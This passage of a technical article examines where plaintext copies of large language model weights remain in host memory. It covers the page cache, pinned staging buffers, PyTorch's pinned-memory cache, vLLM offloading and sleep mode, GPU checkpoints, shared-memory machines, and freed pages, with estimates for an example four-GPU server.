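- "mmap" maps the file. CPU layers use the cached pages directly unless llama.cpp repacks them.
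- "none", formerly --no-mmap, reads CPU layers into private memory. The page cache normally keeps another copy, so 35 GB of CPU layers would take up 70 GB. The kernel can discard the cached half but can only swap out the private half.
- "mmap+mlock", formerly --mlock, maps the file and locks the pages in RAM. The kernel then can't evict them, and clearing the cache has no effect on them while the model runs.
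- "mlock" locks the model in RAM without mapping the file.
- "dio" uses direct I/O where it is available, which avoids adding the weights to the page cache. CPU layers still need a private copy.

Locking weights in RAM helps confidentiality mainly when they are in private memory, because it keeps them out of swap. Unmodified pages from a mapped file don't go to swap, so locking them only keeps the plaintext in RAM longer.

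When llama.cpp added direct I/O, its lead developer commented in a GitHub review that the memory ended up "free instead of buff/cache" after the program finished. This is better than leaving a live copy in the page cache, although free memory can still contain old data.

llama.cpp's default loading mode has changed several times. In January 2026, *llama : disable Direct IO by default* (ggerganov, 2026) switched direct I/O off by default. The default is "mmap" in Debian's manual but "auto" in Mozilla.ai's documentation. Two servers running different versions can therefore leave different copies in memory even when started with the same command. Operators who care about this can set the mode explicitly.

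## Pinned staging buffers for transfers to the GPU

On most servers, weights move from host memory to the GPU in pieces through pinned memory, so each piece is in a plaintext staging buffer for at least as long as its transfer takes. With an ordinary loader, these buffers may total only a few megabytes per GPU. Some faster loaders use gigabytes, and a program that keeps its buffers for reuse can hold the plaintext in them until it exits.

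### Pageable and pinned transfers

Because DMA requires pinned memory, a program either pins the weights itself or lets the CUDA driver, NVIDIA's software for controlling the GPU, stage them. The driver copies the weights through its own pinned buffer, one piece at a time. Weights in a mapped file, in tmpfs or on the heap are pageable, so vLLM's default loader normally uses the driver's buffer.

The additional copy slows the transfer. In an old NVIDIA benchmark, a laptop sent pageable data to its GPU at 2.3 GB per second and pinned data at 5.8 GB per second. On a desktop with a faster processor, the speeds were 5.4 and 6.2 GB per second. According to ezyang, pinning typically makes PCIe transfers two to three times as fast. The gain varies by machine, but it is a reason for fast loaders to manage their own pinned buffers, which can be much larger than the driver's.

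According to a reply in *Cpu-to-gpu data transfer query*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the driver always copies the program's data into its own buffer rather than pinning the program's pages in place, because locking pages for a single transfer is usually slower. Yoshimura and colleagues, however, attribute the heavy kernel load they saw while loading BLOOM to the GPU driver locking page cache pages for DMA. Neither source directly tests whether the driver copies the data or locks the pages. The difference matters little for confidentiality, because the driver's buffer adds only a few megabytes of plaintext to the copy that the program or the page cache already holds.

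### What NVIDIA documents about the driver's buffer

NVIDIA's *API synchronization behavior* states that an ordinary copy from pageable memory returns control to the program once the driver has moved the data into staging memory, although the transfer to the GPU may still be in progress. The program can then safely overwrite its own copy of the weights, but the staging buffer still holds the last piece of them.

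An asynchronous copy from pinned memory returns while the GPU is still reading the program's buffer. If a clean-up routine overwrites the buffer before the copy finishes, the GPU may receive zeros instead of weights, and the model will load without an error but produce nonsense. The program therefore has to wait for the stream (the queue of GPU operations) that carries the transfer before it overwrites the buffer.

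NVIDIA's description omits the size and number of the staging buffers and whether the driver ever clears them. The available estimates come from its developer forum. In one thread, a user estimates the size at single-digit megabytes, says that transfers of up to tens of kilobytes are sent with the GPU's commands instead, and notes that the sizes could change between driver versions. In *Does pageable memory have higher memory consumption than pinned memory?*, another user gives 4 MB, from a vague memory of a test some years earlier, and suggests that there may be one buffer per GPU or one for each direction of transfer. Both believe that the driver allocates the buffer once and keeps it until the driver unloads, but neither claims to know this from the driver's code.

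Suppose each GPU has one 4 MB buffer. Each GPU on the example server receives 35 GB, so the driver refills its buffer about 8,750 times, overwriting the previous piece each time. When loading ends, the four buffers hold at most 16 MB of weights, or about 0.01 per cent of the model.

The last few megabytes of weights may stay in the driver's buffer for weeks, even on a busy server. Only another pageable transfer overwrites them, and a serving program may make few large ones. According to ezyang, vLLM allocates pinned buffers for its inputs when a worker starts and reuses them at every step. Those inputs go straight to the GPU without passing through the driver's buffer.

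An operator could try to overwrite any weights left in the staging buffer by copying a large block of zeros from pageable memory to each GPU after loading. The block should be many times the estimated buffer size, and the copy has to run in the serving process because another process may have a different buffer. This takes a fraction of a second and does no harm, but without documentation from NVIDIA, the operator can't be sure that the zeros reach every part of the buffer.

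### Buffers that the application pins

An application can allocate new pinned memory with cudaMallocHost or cudaHostAlloc. This memory stays allocated until the application calls cudaFreeHost or exits. The application can also pin memory it already has with cudaHostRegister and later unpin it with cudaHostUnregister.

The kernel cannot swap out pinned memory, but it can once the program unpins it. Unpinning does not erase or free the memory, so if a program unpins a buffer of decrypted weights without overwriting it first, the plaintext can reach the swap device.

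NVIDIA's older reference page *cudaMallocHost* recommends pinned memory mainly for staging areas and advises using it sparingly, because it reduces the memory available to the rest of the system. Large AI programs often keep pinned memory allocated, however. ezyang describes a pool in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training large models, that keeps a list of every pinned tensor it has created. When the program "frees" a tensor, the pool only marks it as available for reuse. vLLM also holds its pinned buffers until the process exits. Most of these buffers contain inputs or other working data, but some configurations also keep whole model layers in pinned memory during serving.

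Pinned memory is hard to account for from outside the program. ezyang warns that nothing tracks it per process in a way that would catch excessive use, so an assessor may have to get the figures from the program itself or its loader's configuration.

### PyTorch's cache of pinned memory

PyTorch allocates pinned tensors from its caching host allocator. The allocator keeps pinned blocks for reuse after the program has finished with them, which avoids allocating new ones through the driver.

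Most of what follows comes from ezyang's post, which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted and ezyang edited. It cites specific lines of PyTorch's source code and includes a short test program, so readers can check its main claims.

When the program drops its last reference to a pinned tensor, the allocator waits until the GPU has finished every transfer that uses the tensor's memory block, then adds the block to a list of free blocks. The memory stays pinned, and PyTorch doesn't return it to the operating system. After the test program allocates and deletes a 256 MiB pinned tensor, PyTorch has no pinned memory in use but still holds the 256 MiB.

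Nothing in this process clears the block, so its old contents remain until another tensor overwrites them, and a smaller tensor overwrites only some of them. By default, the allocator rounds each request up to the next power of two. One worker's share of the 470 MB matrix from the previous section is 112 MiB, so it gets a 128 MiB block. If the next tensor to use that block is 70 MiB, the last 42 MiB of the earlier weights remain in the block.

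PyTorch's *torch.accelerator.memory.empty_host_cache* describes a function that releases all unoccupied pinned memory in the cache so that other applications can use it. According to ezyang, this public function is available from PyTorch 2.12, and versions since 2.5 have had a private equivalent for NVIDIA GPUs. The better-known torch.cuda.empty_cache releases only GPU memory, so a clean-up script that relies on it alone will leave every pinned block in place.

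Neither ezyang nor PyTorch's reference page mentions any clearing of the blocks before their release. A program that wants the weights gone has to overwrite them itself, in this order:

1. Wait for the GPU to finish all transfers from pinned memory.
2. Fill each pinned tensor that held weights with zeros, while the program still has a reference to it.
3. Delete the tensors and call empty_host_cache.
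4. Check the result with torch.cuda.host_memory_stats. The "active_bytes" figure is the memory in use, and "allocated_bytes" also includes the cached blocks.

The program has to write the zeros before the deletion because it has no ordinary way to reach a block on the free list.

Operators can also limit the cache through PyTorch's allocator settings. With pinned_max_cached_size_mb set to 64, for example, PyTorch would release each 128 MiB block as soon as its transfers finished. The program would then pin new memory for every large tensor, which takes milliseconds each time. If the example model has 80 layers with seven large matrices each, each worker would make 560 allocations. At 5 milliseconds each, they would add about 3 seconds to loading.

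If the operator sets pinned_reserve_segment_size_mb, PyTorch reserves a region of pinned memory and keeps it until the process exits. PyTorch also keeps, and never reuses, any block allocated while a program records a CUDA graph, a fixed sequence of GPU operations that the program can replay. The graph stores the block's address, so reusing the block could corrupt a later replay. Weights loaded before the recording starts are unlikely to be in such a block.

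ezyang argues that programs should rarely release pinned memory at all, because pinning is slow and most workloads need buffers of the same sizes at every step. The argument depends on a steady workload, and ezyang makes an exception for programs that move between phases with different needs. Loading and serving are phases of this kind. The server won't need its loading buffers again until it loads another model, so it gains little by keeping them.

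By default, vLLM copies weights to the GPU from mapped files, and they don't enter PyTorch's pinned cache unless the loader or another feature explicitly puts them in pinned tensors. An assessor who finds several gigabytes in the cache therefore can't assume they are weights and should find out which part of the program allocated them.

### Why the last pieces remain

Data in a staging buffer is erased only when new data overwrites it. Each new piece of the model replaces the one before, so early pieces are gone within milliseconds or seconds. The final piece stays in the buffer after the last transfer because nothing replaces it. If that piece is shorter than the buffer, the end of the previous piece also remains.

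With a single buffer and a loader that reads the files in order, the data left in the buffer comes from the end of the last file. Suppose the last tensor is the model's output matrix, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible token. If each token's row has 8,192 two-byte numbers, a 4 MiB buffer would hold the rows for 256 of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which is too little to run the model.

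Large parallel buffers can leave more of the model in host memory. On the example server, Yoshimura and colleagues' loader, fastsafetensors, can use up to 64 buffers of 160 MB, about 10 GB in total. Loading a 140 GB model fills each buffer about 14 times. If the loader releases the buffers without overwriting them, they still contain up to 7 per cent of the model.

This remainder does not have to come from the last layers. If each thread reads one file from start to finish, its buffer ends up with the last 160 MB of that file. The example model has 30 files, so the surviving pieces would be spread throughout the model. Overwriting 10 GB takes about a second at 10 GB per second, which adds little to a start-up that happens every few weeks.

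### How much plaintext each loader stages

The most plaintext that a loader's staging buffers can hold at once is

**buffer size × buffers per worker × number of workers.**

This bound covers only the staging buffers, not the page cache or any private copies of the weights. It also limits how much the buffers can contain after loading, unless the loader allocated new buffers during loading and left old ones behind.

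The default safetensors loader uses buffers that belong to the driver, so the bound is about 16 MB on the assumptions above. The bound for fastsafetensors is 160 MB × 16 threads × 4 workers, or about 10 GB. It may use less, because Yoshimura and colleagues describe matching the number of reading threads to the number of files, provided this uses no more than 80 per cent of the CPU cores near the GPU. Thirty threads in total would need 4.8 GB.

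fastsafetensors uses larger buffers but avoids the temporary host copies that dividing a tensor by columns can require. It sends whole files to different GPUs in turn, and the GPUs then divide the tensors and exchange the parts over their own links. In the paper's tests, the loader was 4.8 to 7.5 times faster than the default. Without GPUDirect Storage, however, it still filled the page cache with as much data as the model files contained, so on the example server its buffers would hold only a small part of the plaintext left after loading.

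NVIDIA's open-source Run:ai Model Streamer uses several threads to read tensors from storage into a dedicated buffer in host memory, while sending others to the GPU. The operator can limit the buffer's size. If each of the example's four workers has its own 5 GB buffer, the total is at most 20 GB, plus the copy that vLLM makes of each tensor it receives.

The Model Streamer can read directly from cloud object storage. This avoids the usual step of downloading the files to a local disk first, which leaves a copy in the page cache. A 20 GB buffer that the program later overwrites may therefore expose much less than a 16 MB buffer fed from 140 GB of cached files.

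Tensorizer takes a similar approach. NVIDIA says it streams the model tensor by tensor from a web server or object storage, without first loading the whole model into RAM. The limit on its staging memory therefore depends on the tensor sizes and the number of readers. If each worker runs eight readers and each reader holds one 117 MB tensor, the four workers stage about 3.7 GB. The largest tensors, such as the embedding table, would require somewhat more.

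More readers don't always make loading faster. NVIDIA tested the Model Streamer and Tensorizer with a 15 GB model on one GPU. On the faster of two cloud SSDs, the Model Streamer took 43.71 seconds with one thread, 7.53 with eight and 7.61 with sixteen. Tensorizer took 43.85 seconds with one reader, 10.36 with eight and 10.95 with thirty-two. The storage was already delivering data as fast as it could in practice. If a loader gives each reader its own buffer, going from eight readers to thirty-two would quadruple the staged plaintext without making loading faster.

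NVIDIA sells the GPUs and is comparing its own loader with a competitor's, so its ranking of the two may be biased. The levelling off, which matters for choosing the number of buffers, appears in both loaders' results.

The earlier paper *ServerlessLLM* (Fu, Xue et al., 2024) describes a research platform that starts models on demand. The platform reads weights in 16 MB chunks, using direct I/O to bypass the page cache, and puts them in a pool of pinned memory from which the GPU can read them without another copy. Each chunk is small, but the pool can hold a large amount of weight data.

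Fu and colleagues compared this with memory mapping, where a cold start of LLaMA-2-7B from safetensors files caused about 112,000 page faults. The model takes up about 13 GB, so the kernel brought in roughly 28 pages per fault. Avoiding these faults helped ServerlessLLM load models 3.6 to 8.2 times faster than the existing loaders. Among the individual improvements, direct I/O raised throughput by a factor of 2.1, and pinned memory by a further factor of 1.4.

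However, ServerlessLLM also uses the pool as a cache. It keeps whole models there so that they can start quickly the next time, and the software that manages the pool decides when to evict them. On the example server, the full model would occupy 8,750 chunks, or 140 GB of pinned plaintext. The kernel cannot reclaim that memory, and clearing the page cache does not free it. To apply the bound, an assessor needs to know how many chunks the pool can hold, not just the size of one chunk.

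The 16 MB figure is still useful for loaders that don't cache. Fu and colleagues found it large enough for efficient reading, and NVIDIA also measured good speeds with 16 MiB reads in tests on the Lustre filesystem. With 16 buffers of that size per worker, the example's four workers would stage about 1 GB, a tenth of the fastsafetensors maximum. Developers who want to reduce exposure could try smaller buffers before accepting slower loading.

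| Loader | Staging memory | Bound on the example server |
|---|---|---|
| Default safetensors loader | The driver's buffer, perhaps 4 MB per GPU | About 16 MB |
| fastsafetensors, without GPUDirect Storage | 160 MB per thread, up to 16 threads per GPU | About 10 GB |
| Model Streamer | One buffer per worker, with a configurable limit | 20 GB with a 5 GB limit |
| Tensorizer | One tensor per reader, on the assumption above | About 3.7 GB with 8 readers per worker |
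| ServerlessLLM | Pool of 16 MB pinned chunks that also caches models | 140 GB if the pool keeps the whole model |

The same calculation applies to InstantTensor, another fast loader for safetensors files, using the buffer size and count from the installed version's settings or source code. Some loaders' documentation uses the term "bounce buffers" for these staging buffers, but in confidential VMs the term means shared memory outside the protected region.

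### GPUDirect Storage

GPUDirect Storage is NVIDIA's system for direct transfers between a drive and the GPU. The program still opens files on a Linux filesystem, but calls NVIDIA's cuFile library to read them into GPU memory. If the transfer is direct, host memory holds neither a staging copy nor a page cache copy.

In Yoshimura and colleagues' measurements, fastsafetensors used no host staging buffers and did not fill the page cache when it used GPUDirect Storage. Without GPUDirect Storage, the cache grew to the size of the model. Some safetensors files had headers of odd length, which misaligned the tensors and required an additional copy, but the loader made that copy in GPU memory.

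GPUDirect Storage had only a small speed advantage. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four GPUs, reading peaked at 26.4 GB per second with it and 25.8 GB per second without it. For BLOOM, which used eight GPUs, it was slower because half of the GPUs were attached to a different processor from the drives. Most of the loader's gain came from reading large groups of tensors at once. An operator who tested GPUDirect Storage only for speed might reasonably have turned it off, but keeping plaintext out of host memory is a better reason to use it than speed.

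The system depends on particular kernel modules, libraries, filesystems and host settings. When a machine doesn't meet these requirements, a loader can fall back to ordinary reads. NVIDIA provides a compatibility mode for this, and fastsafetensors has its own fallback, which reads each piece into a pinned host buffer and copies it to the GPU. Yoshimura and colleagues expect the two to behave similarly. On the example server, falling back could put 10 GB of staging buffers and 140 GB of cached weights in host memory, where the operator expects none. The model loads correctly either way, so a successful start doesn't show that the transfer was direct.

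Disk encryption conflicts with GPUDirect Storage in a more basic way. With dm-crypt or ordinary fscrypt, the drive holds ciphertext and the host's CPU decrypts it, so a transfer straight from the drive to the GPU would deliver ciphertext. The system has to read the data into host memory, decrypt it there and then send it to the GPU. An assessor should therefore assume that a server with software-encrypted disks has plaintext weights in host memory during loading, even if its configuration enables GPUDirect Storage.

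A self-encrypting drive avoids the conflict because it decrypts the data before sending it. The plaintext can then go directly to the GPU, although it crosses the link between the drive and the GPU unencrypted. The other possibility is to decrypt on the GPU, which would let the drive hold ciphertext but would require a loader other than Tensorizer or CryptoTensors.

To check a particular machine, an operator can clear the page cache, load the model and run fincore on the weight files. If the files are back in the cache, at least some of the data went through host memory. If they aren't, the data may still have gone through host memory, because a fallback that uses direct I/O stages plaintext in host buffers without filling the page cache. The operator then has to check the loader's logs or cuFile's records to see which path the loader used.

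## Weights that stay in host memory while the model serves

An operator can clear page cache entries and staging buffers without affecting a running model. Some servers also keep weights in host memory on purpose, either because they don't fit in GPU memory or because the operator wants to restart or switch models quickly. Clearing these copies would stop the model or slow its next start, so reducing them requires changing the server's configuration.

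### How vLLM's prefetching offloader works

Offloading keeps some of a model's layers in host memory and sends them to the GPU when the model needs them. This frees GPU memory for a larger model or more requests. One of vLLM's offloaders prefetches, meaning that it starts copying a layer before the GPU reaches it. According to vLLM's source code, it works as follows:

1. While building the model, each worker divides the layers into groups and selects the last few in each group. The operator sets both numbers.
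2. For every parameter in a selected layer, the worker allocates pinned host memory and gives up the GPU memory that the parameter occupied. The loader then writes the weights into host memory.
3. After any final processing of the weights, the worker allocates a small set of GPU buffers for the offloaded layers to share, and starts copying the first of those layers into them.
4. When the model reaches an offloaded layer, the GPU waits for that layer's copy to finish and then computes with it.
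5. The worker then starts copying a later offloaded layer into the same buffer, which overwrites the previous one. After the last offloaded layer it goes back to the first, ready for the next forward pass.

The GPU buffer holds a layer only until another replaces it, and nothing is copied back to the host because running the model doesn't change its weights. The host therefore has the only lasting copy of that layer. The model needs the layer on every pass, so the process has to keep the host copy until the process exits. Pinning keeps these weights out of swap, but on systems where vLLM can't pin memory, it uses ordinary memory, which the kernel could write to disk.

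Host memory can briefly hold two copies of the offloaded weights during start-up. The final processing returns the weights to ordinary host memory while the offloader still holds the original pinned copy. vLLM then copies the processed weights into pinned memory and drops the older copies, whose contents may remain in free memory or in PyTorch's pinned cache.

### The example server with 40 GB offloaded

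The example model has 80 layers of about 1.7 GB each, apart from its input and output tables. If vLLM divides the layers into groups of ten and offloads three from each group, 24 layers go to host memory, or about 40 GB. Each of the four workers keeps a different quarter of that data, about 10 GB, so together they hold one copy. vLLM logs the offloaded amount at start-up as "Total GPU memory saved", but the figure covers only one worker.

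If the drive or the kernel decrypts the files, the page cache may hold another 140 GB of plaintext. Clearing the cache would then reduce the total in host memory from 180 GB to 40 GB.

If each GPU has its own PCIe link that carries 25 GB per second in practice, sending 10 GB over each link takes 0.4 seconds per forward pass. Each pass produces one token per request, so offloading limits each request to about 2.5 tokens per second. Without offloading, a GPU that reads its own memory at 2 TB per second needs about 18 milliseconds to read its 35 GB share of the weights.

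Prefetching barely helps here because copying one worker's share of a layer takes about 17 milliseconds, while computing a layer that is already on the GPU takes about 0.2 milliseconds. When the model processes a long prompt, each layer takes much longer to compute, so more of the copying can overlap with computation. The operator can also increase the number of layers that vLLM prefetches. With three buffers instead of one, vLLM can copy all three offloaded layers of the next group while the GPU works on the seven layers before them, but the buffers use about 1.3 GB of each GPU's memory instead of 0.4 GB.

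Offloading slows the server but gives each GPU about 55 GB for working data instead of 45 GB. If each token of context takes 0.33 MB across the four GPUs, which is typical for a model of this design, the server can hold about 670,000 tokens instead of 550,000, which is too small a gain to justify the slowdown. Offloading makes more sense on a server with only two of these GPUs, where it would raise the total space for working data from 20 GB to about 60 GB, with each pass spending 0.8 seconds on transfers.

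An operator can avoid offloading by adding a GPU, accepting fewer or shorter requests, or quantizing the model. At 8 bits per weight, the example model would take 70 GB but lose some accuracy.

### Other ways to offload layers

vLLM can also let the GPU read pinned host memory directly over PCIe as it computes. The operator turns this on with cpu_offload_gb, which sets the amount for each GPU. Direct access needs no GPU buffers, but the weights still cross the link on every pass. The host copy is the same size and lasts as long as with prefetching, so choosing between the two methods affects speed and GPU memory, not exposure.

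Hugging Face's Accelerate, a library for running models that don't fit on the available GPUs, can put layers in host memory or on disk. For a layer in host memory, it copies the weights to a GPU just before the layer runs and drops the GPU copy afterward. It doesn't prefetch the next layer. It normally runs all the offloaded layers on one GPU, so the example's 40 GB would cross a single link, which would take at least 1.6 seconds per pass.

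With disk offload, Accelerate reads the weights again on every pass. It keeps its own copy of each layer only briefly, but the reads normally go through the page cache. If the kernel decrypts the disk, all 40 GB can stay in that cache as plaintext, and clearing it helps only until the next token. Without the cache, reading the weights from a drive at 3 GB per second would take about 13 seconds per pass. Accelerate may also write the offloaded layers to a separate folder. If the application had decrypted the weights itself, this would put plaintext on disk, so the folder should be on an encrypted volume.

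In mixture-of-experts models, the experts often make up most of the weights, but each token uses only a few experts. vLLM's prefetching offloader can therefore offload only the expert matrices and leave the rest of each layer on the GPU, but it copies every expert in an offloaded layer because the copy starts before the router selects which ones to use. A GPU that reads host memory directly can fetch only the selected experts. Other programs, such as llama.cpp, can run the experts on the CPU, reading their weights from mapped pages.

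All of these methods must keep every offloaded expert in host memory, since any token might use it. If experts accounted for 90 per cent of a 140 GB model, offloading them all would keep 126 GB of plaintext weights there. An assessor therefore can't treat expert offloading as a minor exception when a model runs on GPUs.

### Sleep mode

vLLM's sleep mode releases most of a model's GPU memory without stopping the server process. Operators use it to switch between models, or to free the GPU for training between periods of serving. According to vLLM's *Sleep Mode*, there are two main levels:

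- **Level 1** copies the weights to host memory and discards the KV cache, the working data that the model keeps for each request. Waking the server copies the weights back.
- **Level 2** discards both the weights and the KV cache. The server has to load the weights again after waking.

On the example server, level 1 keeps 140 GB of plaintext in host memory for as long as the model sleeps, even if the operator has cleared every copy left from loading. Five sleeping models of this size would take up 700 GB, and a rarely used model might sleep for days.

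Level 2 still backs up all non-parameter data that the model allocated on the GPU while loading, including tensors calculated from the weights. If a block of GPU memory contains both parameters and other tensors, vLLM backs up the whole block. In the documentation's example, which runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on four GPUs, level 2 frees 80 GiB per GPU and backs up 2.35 GiB per worker, or 9.4 GiB in total. An operator can also name parameters for vLLM to add to the backup. This setting suits training that leaves part of the model unchanged, but an operator who chose level 2 for confidentiality should leave it empty.

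The documentation doesn't specify what happens to the host backup after a level 1 wake. If vLLM keeps it as a pinned PyTorch tensor, dropping the tensor returns its memory to PyTorch's pinned cache with the weights still in it. The awake server could then hold a 140 GB copy that it no longer uses. An operator can compare pinned memory use before and after waking, and release the cache if usage hasn't fallen.

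vLLM (2025) reports that both levels are 18 to 200 times faster than a full reload. Much of the gain comes from keeping the process alive, which preserves compiled GPU programs and other results of start-up. Level 2 keeps that part of the gain. At 25 GB per second per link, level 1 needs at least 1.4 seconds to restore the example's weights. Level 2 has to read them from storage again, which takes about 5.6 to 47 seconds at the drive speeds used earlier for cold starts. Reloading can also fill the page cache again, so the operator should clear the cache after each wake.

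vLLM provides the web endpoints for sleeping and waking only in a development mode, and warns operators not to expose them to users. A single level 1 request copies the whole model into host memory, so a server that doesn't need sleep mode should not have it enabled.

### Pools of models in host memory

Platforms that start models on demand may keep several complete models in a pool of pinned host memory, as ServerlessLLM does, until the pool's own software evicts them.

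The operator can limit the pool's size or evict models after a fixed idle time. A 300 GB pool would hold two models the size of the example model, instead of the seven that would fit in the host's 1 TB, and any others would have to be loaded from storage. The pool could also hold ciphertext, which the loader would decrypt piece by piece on its way to the GPU. At Tensorizer's reported speed, decryption would add about 4 seconds to each start of the example model.

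Another option is to keep recently used weights on the GPU. *Tangram* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that leaves a model's tensors in spare GPU memory after the model stops, then loads only the missing tensors when it starts again. In a trace of requests for eight models, most requests were for the same model as the previous request, so the weights were often still useful. Tangram loaded models up to 6.2 times faster than existing methods and shortened the wait for the first token by 23 to 55 per cent.

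Tangram can fetch missing tensors from a model cache on the CPU side, so operators still need to check host memory. To keep plaintext out of it, they would have to disable that cache or encrypt its contents, and accept slower starts whenever the GPU no longer held the weights.

### Checkpoints of GPU memory

NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint tool suspends a program's use of the GPU. It waits for the GPU to finish its current work, copies the program's GPU memory to host memory and releases the GPU. To resume, it copies everything back.

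The tool works below the serving program, so it can't distinguish weights from other data. A checkpoint of the example server could put up to 320 GB in host memory, of which 140 GB would be weights and the rest mostly users' requests and other working data. The copy stays there until the program resumes or exits.

Operators often combine cuda-checkpoint with CRIU, a Linux tool that saves a running process to disk and restores it later. Several research platforms use CRIU to avoid repeating a model's start-up work. If CRIU saves a process after its GPU memory has been copied to the host, the saved files contain the weights. The operator can encrypt these files or make the checkpoint before loading any weights. The second option still shortens start-up somewhat, but the server must then load the model.

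vLLM has an experimental feature that combines level 1 sleep with the same driver functions. It first moves the weights to host memory and discards the KV cache, and then the driver saves the remaining GPU state there too. This avoids saving users' working data, but the host still needs room for all 140 GB of weights. The feature doesn't accept level 2, so an operator who wants to discard the weights has to use ordinary sleep mode and leave some state on the GPU.

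### Weight cache daemons

With vLLM's "ipc_cache" format, a restarted server gets its weights through CUDA IPC from a separate process, the weight cache daemon. The operator starts the daemon with `vllm preload`. vLLM's documentation doesn't directly state which memory holds the daemon's copy.

The daemon's copy is almost certainly in GPU memory. The handles CUDA uses to share memory between processes refer to GPU allocations, and vLLM's *IPC Engine* uses them to transfer new weights to a running server. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a similar daemon for SGLang, another serving program, that loads and processes the weights once, then keeps them in GPU memory. A new server process points its parameters at the same physical memory, so the GPU holds only one copy. The memory becomes free only after both the daemon and the server have exited.

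Neither project describes a second, permanent copy in host memory. But the daemon's first load can leave the usual copies in the page cache and elsewhere. The operator can clear these once the daemon is ready. An assessor can confirm where a particular version keeps its weights by comparing the daemon's GPU memory use with its anonymous and shared host memory.

LMSYS tested the SGLang daemon with Ling-2.6-1T, a model of about 1 TB, on eight GPUs. Loading took about 495 seconds from disk and 0.63 seconds from the daemon, and total start-up time fell from 8.8 minutes to about 32 seconds. These are the developers' own results. The daemon's first load was no faster than usual.

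The daemon occupies GPU memory even while no server is running, and it supports only some number formats. If a restarted server's settings don't match the daemon's, SGLang can fall back to loading from disk, which puts weights back in host memory. An operator who relies on the daemon should check the log for this fallback after each restart.

NVIDIA has a more general version called GMS (GPU Memory Service), which works with vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. According to NVIDIA, the weights stay in GPU memory after a server process fails, and a second process on the same GPU can use them without needing another copy.

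The table compares these methods on the example server. The times cover only moving the weights, at 25 GB per second per GPU link.

| Method | Plaintext in host memory while the model waits | GPU memory free for other work | Minimum time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, level 1 | 140 GB | Most of it | 1.4 seconds |
| Sleep, level 2 | A small backup, plus any cached files | Most of it | 5.6 to 47 seconds, depending on storage |
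| Host memory pool | 140 GB per model | All of it | 1.4 seconds |
| cuda-checkpoint alone | 140 GB of weights, plus up to 180 GB of other data | Nearly all of it | 3.2 seconds if GPU memory was full |
| Weight cache daemon or GMS | Only what remains from loading | All except the weights' 140 GB | Under a second |

A daemon is the fastest way to restart a single model and needs the least plaintext in host memory. It can't help an operator who needs the GPU for something else in the meantime. Level 2 sleep is then the better choice if the operator can wait a few more seconds, or a minute on slow storage.

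### Machines where the CPU and GPU share memory

The CPU and GPU share a single pool of memory on some machines, including Apple's M-series computers, many laptops with Intel or AMD processors, and NVIDIA's DGX Spark. GPU memory is then part of host memory, so loading a model never moves its weights off the host, and at least one plaintext copy stays in RAM for as long as the model is loaded. A GB200 is different because its CPU and GPU have separate memories, despite the fast link between them.

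Most loading software still treats the GPU as if it had its own memory. It reads the file into the page cache, allocates a GPU buffer elsewhere in the same RAM and copies the weights across. The example model is too large for a DGX Spark's 128 GB, but a 4-bit version would take about 35 GB. An ordinary load could leave 35 GB in the GPU buffer and another 35 GB in the page cache.

The cached copy can take up a large part of such a machine's memory. In *Very slow mmap on DGX Spark that affects model loading*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one reply describes a mapped load that gradually fills the page cache with about 60 GB. The reply suggests making the kernel read further ahead, which roughly halved the loading time on one kernel version but leaves the same data in the cache. Using direct I/O or clearing the cache after loading would eliminate the extra plaintext and free memory for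 the model's working data.

Wang, Yang and Chen (2026), in *UMLoad*, present a research system that avoids the second copy by giving the cached pages themselves to the GPU. It works as follows:

1. When the loader requests a GPU buffer, UMLoad reserves the addresses but doesn't yet assign any physical memory to them.
2. When the loader asks to copy weights from a mapped file, UMLoad checks that the source pages belong to the page cache and that no other process has them mapped.
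3. It removes the pages from the loader's page table and from the page cache, then assigns them to the GPU buffer. The weights stay at the same physical location.
4. If a program later reads that part of the file on the CPU, Linux fetches it from storage into new pages.

The last step preserves the behaviour of an ordinary copy, since neither processor can change the other's data. Because of this step, reading the weights after loading, for a backup or checksum, would create a second plaintext copy. Wang and colleagues saw no such reads in their loading tests.

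On a machine where the CPU and GPU share RAM, the fincore tool would show almost nothing in the page cache after a successful load, but the plaintext weights would still be in that RAM under the GPU driver's control. An assessor therefore has to count the GPU's allocations as host memory.

Wang and colleagues measured peak memory while PyTorch loaded Qwen2.5-7B on an Intel machine. The ordinary loader used 28.60 GiB, about twice the size of the weights, because copy-on-write created a second copy during the transfer. The Run:ai Model Streamer used 15.50 GiB, and UMLoad used 14.27 GiB. These figures exclude growth in the page cache because the kernel can reclaim it. If the cached file is included, the machine may briefly have held three plaintext copies with the ordinary loader.

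UMLoad can reuse only pages whose contents the kernel can read again from a file, and it copies data from anonymous memory in the ordinary way. If the kernel decrypts the disk, UMLoad should be able to reuse the plaintext in the page cache. It would still have to copy weights that an application has decrypted into its own buffers, and those buffers would need overwriting after the transfer, as on any other machine.

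UMLoad reduced average loading time by 72 per cent on the Intel machine, 45 per cent on an AMD machine and 37 per cent on an NVIDIA Jetson. Compared with loaders that already overlap reading and copying, the reductions were 63, 20 and 22 per cent. UMLoad requires modified GPU drivers and works best if the operator rewrites the weight file once to align its tensors, which made the test files 1 to 5 per cent larger. The operator should do this before encrypting the file, on a machine that is allowed to hold the plaintext.

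The final copy of the weights on a shared-memory machine has to stay in memory while the model is in use. An operator can unload the model when it is idle, and faster loading makes this more practical, but the next request still has to wait for the model to reload. The alternative is a machine with separate GPU memory, which usually costs more and may not fit as large a model on one GPU.

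## What remains after memory is freed

Once the GPUs have their weights, an operator can close mapped files, clear the page cache and let the loader drop its buffers. These steps release memory without erasing it. On the example server, clearing the page cache frees the memory holding 140 GB of plaintext but leaves the data intact.

### From the program to the kernel's free lists

Suppose a worker has loaded a 4.7 GB file eagerly and no longer needs the buffer. The memory then goes through the following stages:

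1. The program drops its last reference, and the library that manages the program's heap takes the buffer back. In most Linux programs this is malloc, part of the standard C library glibc. It gives large blocks their own memory mapping and returns them to the kernel immediately. "Large" starts at 128 KiB and can rise to 32 MiB as the program runs, so a smaller tensor may stay in the heap for the program's next request.
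2. The kernel removes the pages from the process's page table and adds them to its free lists. By default, it does not change their contents.
3. When another program needs memory, the kernel takes a page from a free list and fills it with zeros before the program can see it. If the page is for the page cache, data from a file overwrites it. If the kernel takes the page for its own use, it may overwrite only part of it.

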